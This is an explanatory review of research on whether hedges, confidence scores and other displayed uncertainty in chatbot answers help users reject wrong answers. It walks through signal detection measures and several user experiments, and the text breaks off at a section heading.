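# Does displayed uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately, or does it only win their trust?

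## What is displayed uncertainty, and what is it supposed to do?

Displayed uncertainty is any sign of doubt or confidence that the user of an AI system can see, such as the words "I'm not sure", a stated confidence of 85%, or a refusal to answer for lack of knowledge. Most recent work on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones, so a user who doesn't know the subject has little in the text to help them spot an error, and may act on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

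A sign of doubt beside those citations might have prompted the lawyers to look them up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes. Such a notice is the same under every answer, so it can make a user warier in general but doesn't help them choose which answer to check. The displays that researchers study vary from answer to answer, or even from word to word, so in principle they could help a user follow the right outputs and reject the wrong ones.

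### Forms of display

The table applies six common forms to one question, the year in which the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened.

| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems the bridge opened in 1932." |
| Impersonal hedge | "There is uncertainty, but it seems the bridge opened in 1932." |
| Percentage | "The bridge opened in 1932." Confidence: 85% |
| High/low label | "The bridge opened in 1932." Low confidence |
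| Highlighted word | "The bridge opened in 1932", with the year on a red background |
| Abstention | "I don't know when the bridge opened." |

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt about an answer. The two hedges in the table are based on wordings that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) added to a fictional search engine's answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They distinguished personal from impersonal hedges because marketing research had found that hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than "It feels like". They also suspected that users might see doubt as a human trait, especially when it is expressed in the first person.

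Hedges come naturally in conversation, but they are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the stakes. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Percentages remove that ambiguity, but a figure of 65% can look more exact than the estimate behind it.

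Labels and figures usually appear next to the answer rather than in its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, mocked up several versions of a phone conversation about a drug's side effects. One used high and low labels, another used 85% and 30%, and a third expressed doubt in the chatbot's wording ("I can't confirm this information").

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts are uncertain. This matters for language models because one response often contains a dozen separate claims, most of them sound. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore built displays at different levels of detail. A bar represented the whole answer, and its red part grew with the uncertainty. A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A heat map marked single words, with darker red behind the less certain ones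 and an exact value when the user hovered over a word. The search tool in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) was more selective, highlighting doubtful measurements in answers about the cargo space of cars.

Abstention is the far end of the same scale. To collect wordings of doubt, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prompted a model for fifty sentences on five levels, from high confidence down to complete uncertainty and no reply. Unlike the other levels, abstention gives the user no answer to accept or reject. It also differs from a refusal on safety or policy grounds, where the system may well have the answer but withhold it.

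### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are the easiest source of a confidence figure. Villavicencio and colleagues turned them into word highlights by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's tokens, converting the average back into a probability, and subtracting the result from one. If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the averaged probability is about 0.71 and the displayed uncertainty about 29%. But this figure measures uncertainty about the choice of words, and not directly about whether the claim is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "opened" and "was inaugurated" even when the date is not in doubt. Kim and colleagues likewise object that users want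 to know how likely an answer is to be correct, which may differ from the probability of generating it.

A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence, as a number or in words. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this stated confidence from confidence calculated from token probabilities. A stated "85%" is generated text like the rest of the answer, not a direct measurement of the model's internal state.

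The remaining common method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers are 1932, the confidence is 85%. Better versions first group the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that repeated sampling takes more computation than using token probabilities but works without access to them. It adds that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

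These sources can disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated percentages and verbal hedges as four distinct signals for the same question. Studies differ on which is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* traces part of the conflict to how researchers measure the comparison. A user who sees 85% usually cannot tell which method produced it. None of the methods rules out a confident mistake, since a model that learned a false date in training can repeat it twenty times out of twenty. The look of the displayed figures therefore doesn't show their calibration, which is how closely they match actual accuracy.

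### Trust and reliance

The terms for judging such displays predate language models and come from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, usually because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights will give about ten false alarms for each true one. The crew then has good reason to start ignoring it. Users have the same reason to ignore the hedges of a chatbot that hedges on nearly everything.

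In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See explained such failures partly through trust, which they distinguished from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, while reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and that intention influences action, but other factors can intervene at each step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have to rely on a system they trust little. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of what people did, not just a questionnaire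 on trust.

Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. They called the overall match calibration, a word that research on language models now mostly uses for the match between stated confidence and accuracy. They also wanted specificity, by which they meant that trust should depend on the particular function in use and on what the system can do at that moment. A pilot whose trust in an autopilot matches its average record can still follow it on a landing approach where it fails.

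Research on AI advice applies these ideas to single answers. Overreliance means following wrong answers, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which Raees and Papangelis describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

High accuracy does not show that people rely on AI appropriately. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100. A user who accepts every answer is also right 90 times, but follows all ten wrong answers. A user who rejects every answer avoids those ten errors, but loses 90 good answers. Neither user has told good advice from bad. A fall in overreliance alone therefore proves little about a display, and the analysis needs separate measures of how well users tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) and how readily they accept answers in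 general (c).

### The adviser experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one type of experiment, the judge–advisor paradigm. The AI, as advisor, gives an answer, and the participant, as judge, sees it and makes the final decision. Researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often participants followed right and wrong advice, and they compare groups who saw different displays of uncertainty.

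In the sequential version, participants first answer alone, then see the advice and may revise, so researchers can see directly whether the advice changed their minds. When answers are numerical, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is the change in the participant's estimate divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 after advice of 60 has a weight of 0.75. In the concurrent version, participants see the advice from the start. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one; some used both.

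Kim and colleagues chose the concurrent version because they did not expect participants to answer their medical questions unaided. Their 404 participants each faced eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could consult any source they liked. One group had no AI answers, one saw answers without hedges, one saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges on half. The system answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers measured reliance mainly by agreement with the system. This measure is indirect, since a participant may reach the same answer another way, but comparing groups removes most of that problem.

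The researchers chose at random which answers carried a hedge, so hedges appeared on right and wrong answers about equally often. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it also means that participants could not use the hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones. Any benefit had to come from hedges prompting people to take more care or do more checking. The 50% error rate provided enough wrong answers for analysis, but it made the adviser much worse than one people would normally keep consulting.

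### From pilots to chatbots

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is an early test of changing confidence displays. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls from icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

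This result is encouraging for displays that change from case to case, like a chatbot's hedge on a particular answer as opposed to a standing notice. But the setting was favourable, because the pilots were experts doing a familiar job and could see within minutes whether a response had worked. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never find out whether the answer was right. The number of stalls also measures how the flight turned out, which doesn't by itself show how well pilots separated good advice from bad.

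The hope is that uncertainty displayed by language models will save users' attention in a similar way. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. Checking at random will catch four errors on average. If the system marks 20 answers as doubtful and 15 of those are wrong, checking the marked ones catches 15. If it marks all 100, the user can again expect to catch only four. The gain depends on the system marking the answers that are wrong and on the user acting on the marks. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress the second condition, because a reader who sees uncertainty still has to work out what it concerns and whether it is worth checking.

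Users may take a system's expressions of doubt as a sign of good character. Kim and colleagues warned that such expressions could even increase overreliance if they made a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Lee and See had already collected evidence that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to capability. For instance, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A hedge could have a similar effect. People who admit doubt often have some awareness of what they don't know, although Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. A language model can produce the same phrase whether or not the phrase has any link to the chance of error. A user who has seen the system admit doubt about one answer may assume it would also have admitted any doubt about the next, and so not check it.

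## How can better judgment be told apart from mere caution?

If people follow fewer of an AI's answers once some are hedged, they may be rejecting more wrong answers, more right ones, or both. The rate of agreement can't show which, because it doesn't measure whether the AI was right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who becomes equally suspicious of every answer will mostly be rejecting right ones.

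Reported trust is an even weaker guide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI with how often they followed it, and found a moderate correlation of 0.425. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, and agreement itself doesn't measure correctness. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence also tended to report less reliance, so someone who reports low reliance may be checking carefully.

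Trust can also affect how readily people accept both good and bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, saw a classifier's verdict and could then revise their answer. Those who trusted the classifier more were more likely to switch to its verdict, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers measured trust after the task, so it is unclear whether trust led to switching or the reverse. Still, a display of uncertainty that only lowers trust might reduce both kinds of switching.

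### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on imperfect evidence, can separate better judgment from mere caution. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) introduces it with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says of each that they have seen it before. A person with no memory of the faces could get the same perfect score by always saying yes. To measure memory, the test has to include new faces as well, and the analysis has to compare how often the person says yes to old and new faces.

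For AI advice, right answers take the place of old faces and wrong answers the place of new ones. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how credible it is. Right answers seem more credible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that the user follows, and F the share of wrong answers that the user follows. Then:

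d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. User discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make on the user. It is zero when the user follows both equally often. The response criterion, c, is the position of the user's threshold for accepting an answer, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the user tends to accept answers, and a positive c means the user tends to reject them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) used the theory to analyse how people detect an AI's errors, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten datasets.

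In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a user sees them with no display of uncertainty, with display A, or with display B.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 66 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 30) | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| All answers followed | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
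| d′ | 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.42 |
| c | −0.90 | −0.46 | −0.37 |
| Good decisions (right followed plus wrong rejected) | 72 | 70 | 90 |

With no display, the user accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, discrimination (d′) is 0.76 and the threshold (c) is −0.90. Displays A and B each reduce acceptances from 84 to 72, so measuring agreement alone would not distinguish them. Under A, the user rejects five more wrong answers but also seven more right ones. Discrimination stays the same, the threshold rises, and good decisions fall from 72 to 70. Under B, the user rejects 15 more wrong answers and accepts three more right ones.

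Overreliance falls by about a quarter under A, but underreliance doubles, from 7 answers to 14. A paper could truthfully report the first result without mentioning the second. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies selected for their attention to appropriate reliance, and found that 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance.

More caution can still help. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a simulated factory inspection that deducted two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a sound one. If following a wrong answer likewise loses two points and rejecting a right one loses one, the invented user loses 49 points with no display, 46 with A and 16 with B. The best threshold for accepting an answer depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.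 A display that makes people more cautious about drug doses may therefore do some good even if it doesn't make them any better at spotting a wrong dose.

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally around their averages. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can alter d′, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight. Experiments also often show each participant only a few wrong answers, and a participant who follows none of them has an F of zero, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so zero out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. With numbers that small, the correction noticeably changes the result, and researchers do better to estimate d′ over many answers. Readers should also check what a paper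 counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts errors that the user corrects, which reverses the sign of c.

### What other measures miss

Final accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It matters to users, but very different behaviour can produce the same score. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and users who follow half of its recommendations but can't tell good ones from bad. Their decisions are right 50% of the time. One intervention leads them to follow only 30% of recommendations, all of them right. Another leads them to follow 90%, including every wrong one. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. In the second case, users gain by deferring more to an AI that is usually right,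 even though they become worse at choosing when to defer.

Switching measures how often people change their first answer after seeing advice. It shows influence more directly than agreement does, since it excludes people who agreed with the AI from the start. But a switch from wrong to right counts the same as a switch from right to wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, because these don't show whether the advice had any effect. With only two possible answers, the first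 measure corresponds to H and the second to 1 − F, both calculated only on initial disagreements.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance are informative only when read together. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw verdicts without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they were good at recognising wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 30%. They switched to 30% of the right verdicts that contradicted them and to 28% of the wrong ones. Treating these group averages as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.04. The participants were mostly sticking to their first answers, whether the advice was good or bad.

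When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance fell slightly, to 69%. The rise was just statistically significant and the fall was not, which Schemmer and colleagues took as evidence that people were not simply following more advice. The rough d′ does rise, to about 0.23. But the fall in self-reliance may still be real, and comparing two separate significance tests does not show that the highlights affected right and wrong advice differently.

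*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) directly tested whether explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish the two. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, and with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This is roughly what we would expect if examples make people more willing to accept advice in general.

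The relative measures also require participants to answer before they see the AI's answer, which changes the task. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low rate of switching in their experiment. People usually ask a chatbot a question before they have settled on an answer, so a concurrent design, which shows the AI's answer from the start, is closer to ordinary use. But d′ then partly reflects what participants already knew, so measuring a display's effect requires a comparison group that sees the same answers without the display.

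In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows an answer that had a 90% chance of being right has not made a mistake merely because it was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the participant's first answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score this decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI as often as the participants did. The drop from the ideal score to this one is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any further drop to the participants' actual score comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

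Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all of their shortfall against the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a display that only made them follow it less often would have helped very little. The main analysis fits the ideal decision-maker to the experiment's own data, which can overstate what anyone could have known, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

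### Where the experimenter puts the doubt

The results also depend on which answers are marked as uncertain. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, whereas in other experiments the answers marked as uncertain were mostly wrong.

Better placement of warnings can improve a user's decisions even if the user becomes no more perceptive. Suppose a user who knows nothing about the subject rejects every answer that carries a warning and accepts the rest. Again, 70 of 100 answers are right, and 20 carry warnings. If the warnings are random, about 14 fall on right answers and six on wrong ones. The user then follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so d′ is zero, and makes 62 good decisions, fewer than the 70 that come from accepting everything. If 16 of the 20 warnings fall on wrong answers, the same rule produces a d′ of about 1.7 and 82 good decisions.

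Random warnings do help if the user reliably looks up the 20 marked answers instead of rejecting them. The user then catches six errors and loses no right answers, and good decisions rise to 76. Whether hedges have this effect depends on how much people would check without them. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, many participants checked the answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, perhaps partly because the interface displayed links and search prominently. A hedge that works only as a reminder to check would add little in that setting.

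If doubt is placed at random, a disappointing result doesn't show that people would ignore doubt that really did point to errors. Studies that place doubt more often on wrong answers test whether people use a good signal, but the size of the benefit depends on how good the experimenter made it. We can therefore learn little from them about a chatbot that hedges almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Such studies should report how well the doubt separated right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting every answer marked as doubtful then serves as a minimum standard, and users who do worse are not making full use of the information they were shown. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows with a mathematical model that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

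### Advisers that are wrong half the time

The adviser in the hotel-review experiment was right only half the time, as was the one Kim and colleagues used. The classifier was 86% accurate, so it would normally have made about two errors in the 16 reviews each participant judged, but Schemmer and colleagues chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong. This mix makes caution look better than it would be in practice.

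Display A can help or hurt the invented user depending on the AI's accuracy, even if the user's discrimination stays the same. Suppose H and F keep their values with no display and under display A, and only the AI's accuracy changes. If the AI is right 50% of the time, display A raises good decisions from 60 to 63 in 100. It lowers them from 72 to 70 if the AI is right 70% of the time, and from 84 to 77 at 90%. A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues for users who can't discriminate at all gives a similar result. With a 70% accurate AI, each ten-percentage-point drop in how often these users follow it lowers their accuracy by four points. With a 50% accurate AI, how often they follow it makes no difference, and Schoeffer and colleagues restrict their analysis to systems that beat chance.

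Changing the proportion of right answers does not in itself alter H or F, so d′ is safer than accuracy for comparing such studies. But the proportion may still affect how participants behave. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too little on weak systems and too much on strong ones, so a user who has just caught several errors may set a stricter threshold for accepting the next answer than a regular user of a good chatbot would.

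Questions that participants can't answer are also a problem, because the relative measures treat a lucky guess like knowledge. On their own, the hotel-review participants were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so many of their first answers must have been close to guesses. Someone who guesses every time and never changes their mind scores 100% for relative self-reliance and zero for relative AI reliance. Such a person can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones only with outside information, such as an informative display or a reliable source. Easy questions leave little to measure, because people who know the subject will catch most errors without any display.

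## Do hedging words help users reject wrong answers?

Most later work on hedging words starts from Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. They placed the hedges at random, so participants could gain nothing just by rejecting hedged answers. Yet people who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than people who saw none.

### The medical experiment

The researchers chose eight questions that popular search engines did not answer immediately. They took the AI's answers, with links to sources, nearly unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. To create a hedged version, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or "It's unclear, but it seems like", and left the rest alone. In the instructions, they warned everyone who saw AI answers that the answers might be wrong, so any effect of the hedges was in addition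 to the effect of this general warning.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Own internet search (self-reported) | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
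| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Trust beliefs (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about six percentage points and raised accuracy by about nine, or roughly 0.7 more correct answers out of eight. Both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had about half as much effect on each, and neither change was significant. The group without AI answers was the most accurate. Its members searched the internet for nearly every question and took 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 for the group with unhedged answers. The assistant apparently did harm by replacing searches that would have worked better, and first-person hedges undid most of that harm.

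Agreement and accuracy together show which answers people stopped following. Since half of the AI's answers were right, agreement is the average of H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that people followed, while accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F. It follows that for first-person hedges:

change in H = −6.1 + 8.9 = +2.8 points

change in F = −6.1 − 8.9 = −15.0 points

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives +0.7 and −7.3. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, but Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they analysed right and wrong answers separately.

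Participants' attitudes changed less consistently. Their beliefs about the system's competence, honesty and good intentions (trust beliefs) did not differ significantly between the groups. Only first-person hedges reduced participants' willingness to use the system. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". A questionnaire limited to trust beliefs would not have detected the hedges' effect.

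### What a hedge did to the answer it marked

The separate analysis of right and wrong answers also allows a comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The table converts the study's estimates into approximate values of user discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c), which the researchers did not calculate. For the group without AI answers, H and F measure how often people's own answers matched the ones the other groups saw.

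| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 0.885 | 0.670 | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 0.922 | 0.564 | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 0.892 | 0.480 | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 0.948 | 0.672 | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 0.831 | 0.520 | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| Group without AI answers | 0.779 | 0.353 | 1.15 | −0.20 |

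Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3 points and of wrong answers by about 8. People accepted hedged answers a little less readily (the criterion rose from −0.79 to −0.59), but they were about as good at telling right from wrong among hedged answers as among unhedged ones (discrimination hardly changed). Their overall accuracy was also similar on the two, at 75.7% and 73.6%.

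An impersonal hedge had a larger effect than a first-person one on the answer it marked. Acceptance fell by about 12 points for right answers and about 15 for wrong ones. The criterion therefore rose by more than half a unit, and discrimination, if anything, fell. The difference in overall agreement between hedged and unhedged answers was statistically significant for impersonal hedges but not for first-person ones. The comparison between groups showed the reverse.

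These comparisons rest on little data. Each participant in a hedging group saw, on average, only two wrong answers with a hedge and two without. The difference in d′ between hedged and unhedged answers has a rough margin of error of 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. The overall difference in d′ between the no-hedge group and the first-person group, about 0.5, is easier to distinguish from noise and is consistent with the significant rise in accuracy. But that analysis was exploratory, and the researchers excluded 252 of 656 responses for poor quality. Although they set the exclusion criteria in advance, excluding so many responses could still leave groups that differ in more than the hedges.

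### "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear"

When Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges directly with impersonal ones, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Only willingness to use the system differed. The usual summary of the experiment, that first-person hedges work better, is true of the two groups' effects relative to the no-hedge group. People noticed the impersonal hedges about as often as the first-person ones (88% against 90%).

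Participants' explanations suggest why the two wordings might still work differently. Asked when and why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it could not answer the particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. Ten said the question itself was hard, and five thought the hedge was there to encourage them to check. A few suspected other motives. One thought the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", and another thought it wanted to avoid responsibility for mistakes. Someone who sees a hedge as a legal formality has little reason to doubt the answer.

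The wording also affected what people blamed for the uncertainty. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the system is weak, which would give them reason to be careful with all its answers, whereas taking "it's unclear" as a sign of a hard question would give them reason to be careful only with that answer. This explanation fits the acceptance rates for unhedged wrong answers, which were 56% in the first-person group and 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. However, only about 19 people in the first-person group and 7 in the impersonal group blamed the AI, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether those people behaved differently.

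Other evidence suggests that the choice of pronoun matters. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with an assistant called ShapeBot, in which people's reliance depended on whether the advice began "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks" and on how much confidence the wording expressed. They warn that the first person may strengthen any message, including one with unjustified confidence, and cite trivia experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which confident wording increased overreliance.

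### Did people check more?

Caution alone cannot explain the gain in accuracy. By the table's estimates, the no-hedge group made good decisions 61% of the time. If its members had been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and had changed only how readily they accepted answers, they could have reached about 65% at most. The first-person group reached about 69%, so its members must have had better information or made better use of what was on the screen.

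The improvement most likely came from participants checking the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. They also reported relying less on the AI's answer when it was hedged. In free-text comments across both hedging groups, 13 people wrote that hedges led them to search and 11 that hedges led them to use the links. The high accuracy of the group without AI answers shows that searching was an effective way to answer these questions.

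Still, the inference is not firm. Overall, the first-person group reported more searching and more use of links than the no-hedge group, but neither difference was significant. The software recorded no increase in clicks on links under hedged answers, and the two groups spent almost the same time per question. The results for unhedged answers are the hardest to explain. On those, the first-person group reported searching for 23% of questions, only four points more than the no-hedge group, but accepted about eleven points fewer of the wrong answers. Even if every additional search had exposed an error, searching would account for less than half of that difference.

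Closer reading might explain some of the rest. Some participants said they disagreed when an answer seemed to contradict its own links, and one accepted answers whose link titles matched them. Click data would miss this kind of checking. To test whether hedges work through checking, researchers would need to vary both the hedges and the opportunity to check, for example by letting only half of the participants use outside sources. If hedges do work this way, the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones should mostly disappear for people who have nothing to check.

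Sohn, Hong and Park studied checking more directly in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper. Participants judged a chatbot's answers to unfamiliar trivia questions. Half the answers were correct, and some began with "I'm not sure". Each had a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants could not search elsewhere. They opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

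Those differences are large, but the pilot had only six participants, and Sohn and colleagues reported no significance tests. With hedges, adoption fell from 38 to 34 answers out of 60 when the citation matched and from 36 to 30 when it did not. That gap of two answers is weak support for their conclusion that hedges reduced adoption mainly when the citation did not match. The reported rates also fit together poorly. They imply that participants who did not open the source adopted nearly every answer when the source was unrelated but only about six in ten when it supported the answer, although they could not have known the difference without opening it. Sohn and colleagues also did not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so we cannot tell whether hedges helped participants distinguish between them. The pilot is best read as a sign that a hedge can lead people to open a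 source that is one click away.

How much users already check probably matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues closely followed Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, with eight questions and an AI that answered four correctly, but they used visual displays of uncertainty instead of hedges. Their participants all had university degrees and worked next to a built-in search panel. Even those who saw no uncertainty reported searching the internet for about half of the questions, and they accepted 47% of wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' no-hedge group, the figures were 19% and 67%. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in their questions, participants and AI answers. But participants in the later study already checked more, which left less for a reminder to change, and none of the displays raised accuracy.

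### If the assistant were usually right

The benefit of hedges in the medical experiment also depended on the AI being wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, the no-hedge group would make good decisions about 83% of the time and the first-person group about 86%. The gain would shrink from 8–9 percentage points to 3–4. The group without AI answers would drop from the most accurate to the least, at about 77%.

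Impersonal hedges would fare worse. With an assistant that is right half the time, they improve decisions by about two points on the answers they mark, compared with unhedged answers in the same group. With one that is right 90% of the time, they would worsen decisions by about nine points, because people would reject many more right answers than wrong ones. These projections assume that people would treat a good assistant exactly as they treated a poor one, which is doubtful. Still, they show why a developer could not add random hedges to an accurate chatbot and expect the improvement that Kim and colleagues found.

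### How much doubt to express

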